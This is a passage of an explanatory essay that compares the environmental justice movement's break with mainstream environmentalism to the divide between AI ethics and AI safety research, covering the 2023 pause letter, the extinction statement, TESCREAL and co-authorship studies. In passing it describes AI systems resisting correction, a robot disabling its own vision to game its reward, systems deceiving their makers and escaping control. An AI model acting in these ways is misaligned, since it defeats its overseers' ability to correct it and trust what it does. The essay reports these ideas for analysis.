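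Civil rights groups sent another letter in 1990 to eight of the large environmental organisations. AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) reports that the organisations mostly admitted they had hired few minorities but denied that racism was the reason. In the Los Angeles Times article *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, the president of the Wilderness Society said that five of its 130 professional employees were minorities. The Sierra Club and others invited community groups to meet their members and promised to recruit more widely. The Natural Resources Defense Council joined a lawsuit against a toxic waste incinerator planned for a minority neighbourhood in Los Angeles.

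Michael Fischer, who ran the Sierra Club, first reacted to the letter with "irritation and resentment", but he soon found it useful against his own board. One board member had complained that Fischer was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". Other recipients thought Moore had misjudged them. In 2010 Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund told High Country News that the demand to leave communities of colour ignored his group's good relationships there. A retired president of Friends of the Earth said the signers had not realised how much his organisation already emphasised social justice.

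Besides shame, the large groups had practical reasons to respond. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in April 1990 that they risked losing foundation grants to smaller competitors unless they became more diverse. They were also about to ask poor countries to make economic sacrifices for the climate, which would be awkward for organisations with almost entirely white staffs. A later president of Earthjustice, formerly the Sierra Club's legal arm, called the letter "a flashpoint" among several related causes.

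Some of the changes lasted. The Sierra Club hired its first environmental justice organiser in 1992. By 2010 it had 12, with an annual budget of about $1 million; the club's revenue in 2008 was $87 million. Audubon opened eight centres in cities. The National Parks Conservation Association set up a cultural diversity programme by 1996 but ended it in 2003.

### Same pollution, different diagnosis

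Both sides wanted cleaner water, but they disagreed about what was wrong. Nixon had blamed a faulty system rather than wrongdoers. The sociologist Robert Bullard opens his chapter *Anatomy of Environmental Racism and the Environmental Justice Movement* by asking why some communities get "dumped on" while others escape, and why officials enforce the rules strictly in some places and not in others. Someone who starts from these questions will blame unequal power, and will want a say in where plants are built as well as lower limits on their emissions. Researchers in AI ethics would later make a similar complaint about AI safety.

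According to an essay in The Atlantic, environmental justice advocates' first big criticism of mainstream environmental law was that it did not deal with how harms and benefits were distributed. The law already dealt with human health, so the dispute was not simply nature against people. When the EPA banned the pesticide DDT in 1972, its administrator mainly cited harm to fish and birds, but an appeals court told the agency to say more about cancer. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *What Does Environmental Protection Protect?*, finds that the EPA did not propose to ban a pesticide entirely for the sake of wildlife until 1989. Officials were therefore protecting people for most of those years, but they paid little attention to which people they protected.

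The complaint about wildlife applies more to the private groups. In 1990, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Green' Is Not White* quoted a Black journalist who wrote that Black boys in inner cities were dying of asthma at three times the rate of white children, while most environmental groups spent far more energy on dolphins and whales.

The two sides also disagreed about which label included the other. The Sierra Club came to treat environmental justice as a programme within environmentalism. A later reply from the movement, High Country News' *letter of intent*, argues that people of colour had been inviting environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic, social and environmental justice, not asking for a place on the environmental agenda. Moore defined the environment as the places "where we work, live and play", and also where people pray and go to school, which makes a wilderness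 that nobody visits a peripheral concern.

In October 1991, activists met for four days in Washington at the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. Bullard writes in *Environmental Justice in the Twenty-First Century* that more than 650 leaders came, from all fifty states and as far away as the Marshall Islands. The church that sponsored the summit puts attendance at around 1,100. Delegates adopted 17 *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991), whose preamble refers to the sacredness of "Mother Earth" and the taking of lands and communities. The principles cover Native American treaties and compensation for victims of pollution, as well as lower consumption and respect for ecology. Bullard says the meeting widened the movement from toxic waste to housing, transport and safety at work.

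Fischer and John Adams, the director of the Natural Resources Defense Council, went on stage at the summit, listened to three hours of criticism and had three minutes to reply. The next year Fischer called for a "friendly takeover" of the Sierra Club by people of colour and said that environmental justice must be the club's primary goal. Kevin DeLuca, a professor of communication at the University of Utah, objected that society already spends far more on human problems than on wilderness, and that the club could not spend the same money on both cities and wild land in Utah. This is the best argument against extending the frame, and better wording could not settle it because it was about the budget.

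### What the new name did for organisers

Benford and Snow count environmental justice as one of the few master frames. Taylor (2000), in *The rise of the environmental justice paradigm*, agrees and argues that talk of injustice mobilised people effectively. Her later figures help show whom it mobilised. Of 330 environmental groups of people of colour listed in directories from 1992 and 1994, about four-fifths dated from before 1990, and 61% had not begun as environmental groups. Sixteen percent of those founded in the 1970s had been environmental from the start, compared with 63% of those founded between 1990 and 1994.

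These figures suggest that the name mainly gave existing civil rights, church and farmworker networks a new common cause, and then made it more natural to found environmental groups. It did less to unite people of colour with white people. About a quarter of the groups served a mix of people of colour, but only 3% served people of colour together with white people, although the movement wanted broad coalitions across race and class. The directories were specifically for groups of people of colour, so they would have missed many groups that included white people.

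In a 1993 study that Benford and Snow rely on, the sociologist Stella Čapek examined Carver Terrace, a neighbourhood of mostly Black homeowners in Texarkana, Texas. In 1984 the federal government declared it a Superfund site, which meant it needed a major toxic clean-up. Residents later organised and won a federal buyout and relocation. Čapek linked their ability to mobilise to the environmental justice frame. In her account, the frame came both from local groups, who noticed a pattern in their grievances, and from national organisations, which gave them the term for it.

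Benford's old objection applies to Carver Terrace, because a researcher attributed the campaign's success to its frame afterwards. Carver Terrace can be compared with a low-income, racially mixed neighbourhood in Ponca City, Oklahoma, where residents found orange, foaming sludge in their basements. They formed a group called Ponca City Toxic Concerned Citizens and camped for three months on the lawn of the state capitol. In April 1990 the oil company Conoco agreed to a $23 million settlement to buy 400 homes and compensate another 500 families. The residents had campaigned against toxics and had not put racial injustice in their group's name. A neighbourhood could evidently win a buyout without the new label, though the label may have mattered more where residents could not sue a rich company.

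By January 1993 the name had reached the front page of the *New York Times*. *Pollution-Weary Minorities Try Civil Rights Tack* (Suro, 1993) described hundreds of Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian groups fighting pollution in separate local protests "under the banner of environmental justice", so a reader could now see them as one movement.

### The order of 1994 and its end

The EPA took up environmental justice only in 1990, after long pressure from local groups, as Bullard recalls in *Environmental Justice in the 21st Century*. In February 1994 President Clinton signed an executive order requiring every federal agency to make environmental justice part of its mission. Agencies had to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of their work on the health and environment of minority and low-income people. They created offices and posts for this, and in 1998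 the EPA issued interim guidelines for recognising unequal exposure.

It is easier to give the name some credit in this case, because pollution law had no category for a neighbourhood with five factories, each within its legal limits. The order required officials to look for race, poverty and pollution in combination, as activists had spent a decade teaching people to do. It is much less clear that the air in those neighbourhoods improved as a result. In 2007 Bullard and others found that the unequal impact of hazardous waste plants on people of colour had grown worse over twenty years.

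Clinton's order lasted almost 31 years, until President Trump revoked it on January 21, 2025. The revoking order, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025), is about diversity programmes and barely touches on pollution. It lists Clinton's order first among the measures it revokes, ahead of two on diversity in the federal workforce and one on employment discrimination. A day earlier, Trump had revoked two later orders related to environmental justice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*. His administration also told agencies to close "environmental justice" offices and end the positions in them, in an instruction quoted by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program in *Trump Rescinded Clinton's Executive Order 12898 on Environmental Justice*.

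The frame that had brought civil rights groups into the movement in 1987 thus made its main federal achievement a target in a campaign against diversity policy. But the name cannot be the whole reason. Clinton's order had the same title throughout four later presidencies, and it survived them all, including Trump's first term, as E&E News noted in *Trump scraps Clinton EJ order, calling it 'discrimination'*. Trump's priorities changed between his two terms. The order was also easier to undo than a statute such as the Clean Air Act, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress. The movement under the older, vaguer label had won statutes when both parties were competing for its supporters, an advantage environmental justice groups never had.

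### "The Death of Environmentalism"

Others attacked the category of "the environment" itself. In October 2004 the political strategists Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus released an essay, *The Death of Environmentalism*, at a meeting of foundations that funded much of the movement's work. They had interviewed leading environmentalists and wanted to know why the movement's large, rich organisations had achieved so little on global warming. They blamed the movement's "most basic assumptions about what does and doesn't get counted as 'environmental'", a phrase that Sagoff quotes.

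Shellenberger and Nordhaus argued that environmentalists treated the environment as separate from people and saw their job as protecting it. Environmentalists therefore defined global warming as too much carbon in the air and proposed technical remedies, such as stricter fuel standards for cars, which car workers and their unions saw as a threat to jobs. In their view, if the same campaigners had asked what was stopping American companies from building cleaner cars, they might have ended up working on the industry's health care costs, which are not usually considered an environmental issue, and won the unions as allies. Shellenberger and Nordhaus wanted a large programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs instead of another environmental campaign.

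Carl Pope, then head of the Sierra Club, replied that the essay was unfair and that global warming was an unusually hard problem, so it was a poor basis for judging the whole movement. In *The Soul of Environmentalism* (2005), Michel Gelobter and several colleagues argued from an environmental justice perspective that Shellenberger and Nordhaus had overlooked the activists who had been linking pollution to jobs, health and civil rights for twenty years. Their complaint is hard to dismiss, since Moore's 1990 letter had already accused the large groups of cleaning up the environment at the expense of working people.

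Shellenberger and Nordhaus were right that the label shaped which issues campaigners considered theirs, but they did not show that a different label would have produced a climate law. Cutting carbon threatens powerful industries and costs money now for benefits that come later and mostly to other people. A movement for clean energy jobs would have faced the same obstacles. Sagoff shares their worry about the category but wants to narrow it. He fears that climate change, which affects the economy, industry and "just about everything", will take over environmentalism, and he wants environmentalists to defend particular wild places that people know and love.

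### A name with a party colour

The older label, meanwhile, lost much of its appeal in both parties. In Gallup polls, 76% of Americans considered themselves environmentalists in 1989, but only 42% did in 2016. In 1991 the figure was 78% among both Republicans and Democrats. By 2016 it had fallen to 27% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats.

The gap between the parties grew from nothing to 29 points, but many Democrats had also stopped calling themselves environmentalists, so partisanship cannot explain the whole decline. Some people may no longer have felt a need for the label once the worst smog had cleared and rivers had stopped catching fire. Others may have come to see an environmentalist as an activist rather than as someone who recycles. The polls can't separate these reasons or show whether people who dropped the label also turned against environmental policies.

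Experiments on climate wording come closer to isolating the effect of a name. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, calling it "global warming" for some and "climate change" for others. Among Republicans, 44.0% said "global warming" was real and 60.2% said "climate change" was. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two wordings, at 86.9% and 86.4%. Using "climate change" instead of "global warming" therefore narrowed the gap between the parties from 42.9 points to 26.2.

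That is a large effect for two words, but the questions also described temperatures differently. The first group read that temperatures may have been "going up", and the second that they may have been "changing". A Republican who thought the climate had always varied could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Part of the difference may therefore come from the questions' different meanings rather than the political associations of the name.

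Other researchers found smaller effects of wording when they asked about something other than belief. Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick (2011) asked Americans to rate how serious the problem was. Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious than "global warming" and Democrats did the reverse, so the sample as a whole rated the two the same. Respondents in a similar experiment across 31 European countries also rated them the same. In 2024 Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global heating", on 6,132 people in 63 countries, and none of the terms changed how willing people were to act.

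Villar and Krosnick did find that Americans supported climate policy less when the survey described the added cost of fuel and electricity as higher taxes instead of higher prices. Unlike a new name for the problem, that wording included information about how people would pay.

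## How "AI ethics" and "AI safety" came to name two camps

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" began as separate names that two sets of researchers adopted for separate problems at about the same time. Neither field split off from the other, whereas environmental justice activists rebelled against a label that other people already held. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s, when companies and public bodies were starting to rely on AI systems. For several years most of the two groups worked apart. Researchers in each field have complained about the other's priorities for almost as long as the fields have existed, but the quarrel became widely known during ten weeks in the spring of 2023, over an open letter and a one-sentence public statement.

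### From superintelligence to accidents

AI safety began with people who worried about machines that did not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described how a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had also been making this argument. These ideas reached a wide audience. *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a hostile article in Current Affairs, noted that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had between them spoken at the United Nations, written bestsellers and got onto Barack Obama's reading list.

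*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) moved the term "AI safety" closer to ordinary engineering. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They described five problems, using an office-cleaning robot as their running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, disable its own vision if it was rewarded for seeing no mess, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket to find out what happens. The other two problems were how to supervise a system when checking every decision is impractical, and how to make it behave sensibly in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. The researchers argued that these problems could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the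 discussion "unnecessarily speculative".

The visionaries of AI safety kept their place in the field, unlike Eric Drexler, who was pushed to the margins of nanotechnology. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues thanked Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, for helpful discussions. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. From then on, "AI safety" could refer to accidents with a cleaning robot or to human extinction.

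Amodei and colleagues also limited "AI safety" to the prevention of accidents. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, and near the end they listed these as related problems with "both urgency and great promise". A researcher on biased algorithms would have found her subject praised but placed outside "AI safety".

Much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions drew people into the community and gave them shared values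 and methods. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The community survived when his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

AI safety research also developed without much of the usual academic infrastructure. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected the field's papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone and had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One likely disadvantage was that they seldom had to defend their assumptions to people from other fields.

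### From biased decisions to a conference

The people who became known for AI ethics started from decisions that computers were already helping to make. On 12 December 2014 some of them met in Montreal for a one-day workshop at a large machine-learning conference. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers, Hardt and Barocas (2014), pointed to growing anxiety about the use of such systems in employment, healthcare, education and policing. They cited a review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered that year, which warned of harms beyond the loss of privacy. Cathy O'Neil, who had left a job in industry in 2011 to study these questions, was excited that the workshop happened at all. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that hardly anybody else seemed to be thinking about them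 when she started.

The workshop grew into a conference called FAT*, short for fairness, accountability and transparency. Its organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law at the February 2018 meeting, at New York University's law school. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented a study there of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. The organisers renamed the conference ACM FAccT right after the 2020 meeting. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), also began in 2018.

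Civil rights lawyers and campaigners could easily recognise the subject of AI ethics, because discrimination in hiring and policing was a long-standing grievance, even if the tools were new. The FAccT organisers of 2019 included a statistician from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group as well as university researchers. One of the two general chairs worked at Microsoft Research, so the AI ethics camp had ties to large technology companies too. It had nothing like effective altruism, a movement that had rich donors and regularly recruited students.

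### "Near-term" and "long-term"

In June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the AI researcher Kate Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence from people such as Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from the sexism and racism that people were building into systems already in use. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) made a similar case to scientists in *Nature*, just after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI.

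"Near-term" and "long-term" became the usual words for the two sets of concerns. Bias and loss of control are different topics, and somebody can study one without slighting the other. Labeling them by time turns a choice of subject into a claim about what everyone else should do first. Calling discrimination "near-term" suggests that it will pass or that it is small beside what is coming, while calling extinction "long-term" makes it easy to reply that it can wait.

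The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also inaccurate, as *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) explains. Discrimination and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI might do serious damage within ten years or might already be doing some. "Near-term" makes the people it describes sound short-sighted, and "long-term" can sound self-congratulatory. "Long-term" is also easy to confuse with longtermism, but a woman who thinks AI might kill her children in 2035 can worry about that without a theory about the distant future.

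The two kinds of harm also overlap. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the social and political damage done by existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would cope badly with a pandemic. In the other direction, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the accident categories from 2016, which had been illustrated with an imaginary office robot, and matches each with real accidents involving a deployed system.

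"Ethics" and "safety" are hardly better as names for the two sides. Some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who would count as "safety". And if "safety" means only preventing extinction, a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match would not be a safety problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that researchers in the field often define it as preventing harm from AI, which would include bias and privacy, but then talk and act as if it mainly meant preventing catastrophe. They want researchers to follow the broad definition in practice. Safety researchers would then face more competition for the field's grants and seats at policy meetings, and ethics researchers would have to work under a name they associate with their opponents.

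### Ten weeks in spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in mid-March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for technical safety research.

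The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" seems intended to appeal to both camps. Its opening questions cover propaganda and lost jobs, then "nonhuman minds" and the loss of control over civilisation. Its first footnote cites Bostrom, but also "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper from the FAccT conference. Sociologists who study social movements call this approach frame extension.

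More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. A forum post, *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, lists signatories including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some of the early signatures were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

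The letter cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, but these possible allies refused to back the letter. Their paper had warned that companies were training ever larger language models on text that nobody had properly examined. Such models absorb the prejudices in the text, use a great deal of energy and produce sentences so fluent that readers imagine a mind behind them. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and both lost their jobs there in a conflict that began over the paper. In a statement on 31 March, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and pointed out that they had made some of them first. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.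 They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

Mitchell gave further reasons in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, that the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million.

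The institute replied the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms, and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, harm to workers and environmental damage. They said they had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against such harms, and that these challenges and the larger ones were not mutually exclusive.

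Both sides therefore wanted watermarks, outside scrutiny and rules with legal force, but they disagreed too much about the source of the danger to sign the same letter. The drafters feared what the machines might become, while the four critics blamed what companies were doing with the machines they had. The critics also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" was good advertising for the firms that sold them, so in their view signing would have helped the companies, whatever the letter demanded. The American peace groups of the 1980s had split over blame in the same way.

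No leading laboratory announced a pause. Six months later, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk, citing a stricter draft of the EU law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These events also followed the release of ChatGPT, which had put a capable language model in front of the general public in late 2022, so politicians would probably have held some hearings without the letter.

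On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help them. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

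These last three ran companies that the March letter had asked to stop. They could sign in May because the sentence committed them to nothing. It named a problem without assigning blame or proposing a remedy, so it contained only half of one of the three parts of a frame. This helped attract signers, but it left each free to think that the remedy was a treaty, more research or letting his own firm develop advanced AI first. It also confirmed some critics' suspicion that executives were comfortable talking about extinction.

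The people who did not sign the statement seem to have had different reasons. Meta's leaders did not sign, and the company's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, later said that people should attend to "current problems" instead of "speculative future risks". CIO Dive noted that no one from Amazon or Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked, had signed either. The Center for AI Safety had said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, but the one-sentence statement did not mention them. In June, the editors of *Nature* called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* answers them with a familiar rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't establish how much of the discussion extinction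 should take up.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

According to the distraction argument, attention and money are limited, and talk of extinction draws both away from problems like biased hiring programs because extinction is more dramatic. Companies benefit, because a future danger brings them no lawsuits today and makes their products sound powerful. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the resentment behind the argument. People who had spent careers documenting harm from algorithms had struggled to get funding, and some had lost their jobs for it. Then they watched newer organisations with richer donors advise governments. Some people in the AI safety camp dispute that this imbalance exists.

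*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the causal steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, which in turn draw attention away from present harm. The paper responds that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry, and that investment need not draw attention away from harm. It concedes more to another version, which concerns the prominence of technology executives in the debate. Executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms. These objections leave the distraction argument unproved but do not refute it. They also show that it contains several claims, each of which needs different evidence.

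One of the claims is about the public, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick convenient ones afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how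 much they would matter.

In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, perhaps because alarming news about AI makes people more wary of it in general. Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that the two would matter about equally.

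One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation, though a small effect remains possible.

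The experiments have limits that matter more than this one number. People read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from seeing years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, because a high score for one didn't require a lower score for another. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the earlier experiments, but their main test uses the ratings.

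A legislative committee that spends its one hearing in June on runaway systems cannot spend it on tenant screening, even if every member cares about both. The chair also has to decide whom to invite, and an expert on one subject will seldom raise the other. A foundation with a fixed budget must make similar choices. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that one concern distracts individuals from the other, but leaves open what happens to funding, regulatory attention and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view. Critics could point to the British government's decision to hold a summit on "AI safety" in November 2023.

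A large grant for extinction research does not show that research on bias lost money. Effective altruist donors might otherwise have paid for malaria nets or work on pandemics, in which case researchers on bias lost nothing. A real loss is more likely to be found at a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research. Fear of extinction might also have increased the total attention to AI, by persuading legislators to hold hearings they would not otherwise have held. To settle the matter, someone would have to follow particular budgets and committee calendars over several years and compare them with those in places where extinction was less in the news, rather than rely on surveys of the public.

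### The charge about ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further than the distraction argument. They criticized the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task, and their criticism extended to many people who say they want to make AGI safe. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four concern human enhancement, life in space and the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here means a community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.

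*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes what Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies have in common. They trace all seven through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, and find that the groups share many members and expect either paradise or doom. They quote prominent members on race and intelligence to argue that the eugenicists' prejudices persist. They also name billionaires, including Musk, Bankman-Fried, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, who have together put tens of billions of dollars behind these ideas.

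Two other parts of their case do not depend on that history. First, the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that engineers can test a system with a definite purpose but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. Second, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. A company racing to build AGI can call itself an AI safety organisation, and so present the danger it creates as a reason to trust it. This is the charge of capture again, and one could check it by comparing how companies that use the "safety" label behave with how other companies do.

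Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the acronym helps outsiders see assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that AI will determine much of the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders. In Brennan's view, however, Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the acronym's seven ideas as a believer in all of them. Many effective altruists fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism or in settling space. Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whether or not they accept longtermism.

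Brennan is right that the origins of a belief cannot show whether it is false. Whether advanced systems are likely to escape control does not depend on what anyone's intellectual ancestors thought about heredity. But origins do bear on trust. A person from a group that eugenicists once targeted has a reason to ask who will decide what counts as a good future, and an argument about probabilities does not answer that question. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* supports a milder version of the charge, that people who share moral convictions, forums and funders have come to influence policy for everyone else.

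TESCREAL is also an umbrella label, but opponents of the people it describes invented it, and hardly any of those people use it for themselves. It groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen, although they want opposite policies. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. That position is closer to Yudkowsky's than either is to Andreessen's.

### Common causes, remedies and opponents

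Others have tried to reconcile the camps on practical grounds. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* finds that both worry about competition between companies and the companies' weak accountability. A firm that hurries a product to market may skip tests for both bias and dangerous behaviour. If so, a rule that slows the firm down would help with both problems. Some remedies address only one, since measuring error rates by race will not stop a system from deceiving its makers. But mandatory testing, disclosure and liability are useful against a wide range of harms, and in March 2023 the two sides separately asked for some of the same things.

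Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, by a writer in the safety camp, argues that the two camps share an opponent in the large technology companies. Two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI in the United States, and safety groups spent far less than the technology giants. People from both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which suggests that they could back the same law when one was proposed. The writer also suspects that Clegg's concern for present harms was meant to keep the two camps quarrelling.

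This appeal has a weakness, which is that many people in AI safety work for the opponent, the technology industry. The heads of three leading laboratories were among the most prominent signatories of the field's May 2023 statement. An ethics researcher whom Google had pushed out might reasonably want to know which side those colleagues would take in a fight over regulation.

Some organisations worked together anyway. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against the use of algorithms in California bail decisions. They asked for three specific US policies to address, in the words of the letter's title, "both present harms and emerging threats".

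## How far apart the two research fields are

Two recent studies counted how often people in AI ethics and AI safety write papers together, answer each other's arguments and attend the same conferences. Both found the fields far apart, but the main figure in each is weaker evidence of this than it first seems.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, but two, FAccT and AIES, focus on ethics, and one covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". They kept papers that contained at least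 one keyword. Many of these were irrelevant, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard any paper whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that person's papers. They then kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

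Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They measure it as the share of links that join two people from the same field, which they put at 83.1%.

Suppose four safety researchers and four ethics researchers have ten links among them, and eight of those links join people from the same field. Homophily is then 80%. To test whether chance could explain this, we can keep the links fixed and randomly reassign the eight field labels. Each person then shares a label with three of the seven others, so on average about 43% of the links, or roughly four of the ten, will join people with the same label. If very few of 1,000 such reassignments produce as many as eight matching links, chance is a poor explanation.

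Statisticians call this kind of comparison a null model. Roytburg and Miller also used a second one to check whether the result comes only from a few people having very many co-authors. It keeps everyone's label and number of links but changes who is linked to whom. The real figure was well above what either null model produced.

### What the 83% measures
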